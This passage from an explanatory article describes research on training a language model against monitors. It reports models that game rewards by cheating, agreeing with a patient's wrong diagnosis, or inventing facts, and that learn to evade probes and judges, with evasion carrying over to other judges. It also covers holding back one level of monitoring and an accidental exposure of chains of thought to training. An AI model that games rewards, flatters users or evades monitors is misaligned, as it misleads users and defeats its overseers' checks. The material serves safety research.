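With weak or infrequent penalties, the model learned to cheat despite the penalty. Strong penalties suppressed cheating more often but encouraged the model to evade the monitor. In the harshest setup, the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers while its activations moved away from what the probe detected.

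A gentler option is to drop flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. Doing this with the probe prevented drift altogether, although the model still found cheats that the probe missed. Using easier problems also helped, because honest solutions then earned more reward. Without a monitor, the model cheated in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easier ones.

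Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks by making the monitors more sensitive, using easier problems, choosing a stronger judge and dropping the answers that the probe flagged. In a medical chat, the model could raise its score by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Using either the probe or the judge reduced such agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the model could raise its score for detail by inventing facts. The judge removed this problem, but the probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The probe caught about 30% of the inventions that emerged during the model's training, compared with 68% on the probe's own training set.

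These results come from one small model with known loopholes. A larger model might evade monitors more skilfully, and its trainers might have better monitors. No method in the study eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

### Keeping one level out of training

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, so an overseer might correct the model at one level and keep another as an independent check. For example, a company could penalise bad actions but never reward or penalise the written reasoning. If the model learned to hide its bad actions from the monitor used in training, its reasoning might still reveal them.

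Suppose training against the probe reduces its catch rate from 90% to 20%. If the text reader still catches 80% and the two monitors' errors are independent, counting a flag from either one catches 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 84% of the remaining flaws. If the model's evasion also reduces the text reader's rate to 50%, the combined rate falls to 60%.

Wong and colleagues found that evasion can spread between monitors, at least when they read the same text. They took answers from runs in which the Qwen3 235B judge had lost 43% of its accuracy and gave them to three judges not used in the training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs, but a different language model reading the same answers is clearly not an independent check. A monitor at another level may share fewer weaknesses, which is a reason to hold back a whole level and not just one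 monitor.

Training pressure can also affect a level that the company meant to leave alone. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, in an error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure makes the reasoning harder to trust as an independent record, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning became misleading. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalising only a model's output can obscure its reasoning, so a company may change the reasoning without scoring it.

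Acting on the held-back monitor's results creates the same pressure, but more slowly. Suppose a training method always produces a flawed model, and the monitor catches nine in ten of them. If a company discards each model the monitor catches and trains another, the chance that a flawed one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, assuming the misses are independent. The company would do better to look for the cause of the flaw and change the training method.

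Since any detector may fail under enough pressure, some researchers prefer defences that don't depend on detection. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues against treating interpretability as the only reliable way to detect deception. One reader replied that AI control research usually assumes such detection methods will fail and relies mostly on what the model can't do. Nanda agreed in principle. For example, an agent without internet access can't publish a malicious package, whatever it intends. But somebody has to check that the access is off, which nobody had done properly before Anthropic's incidents.
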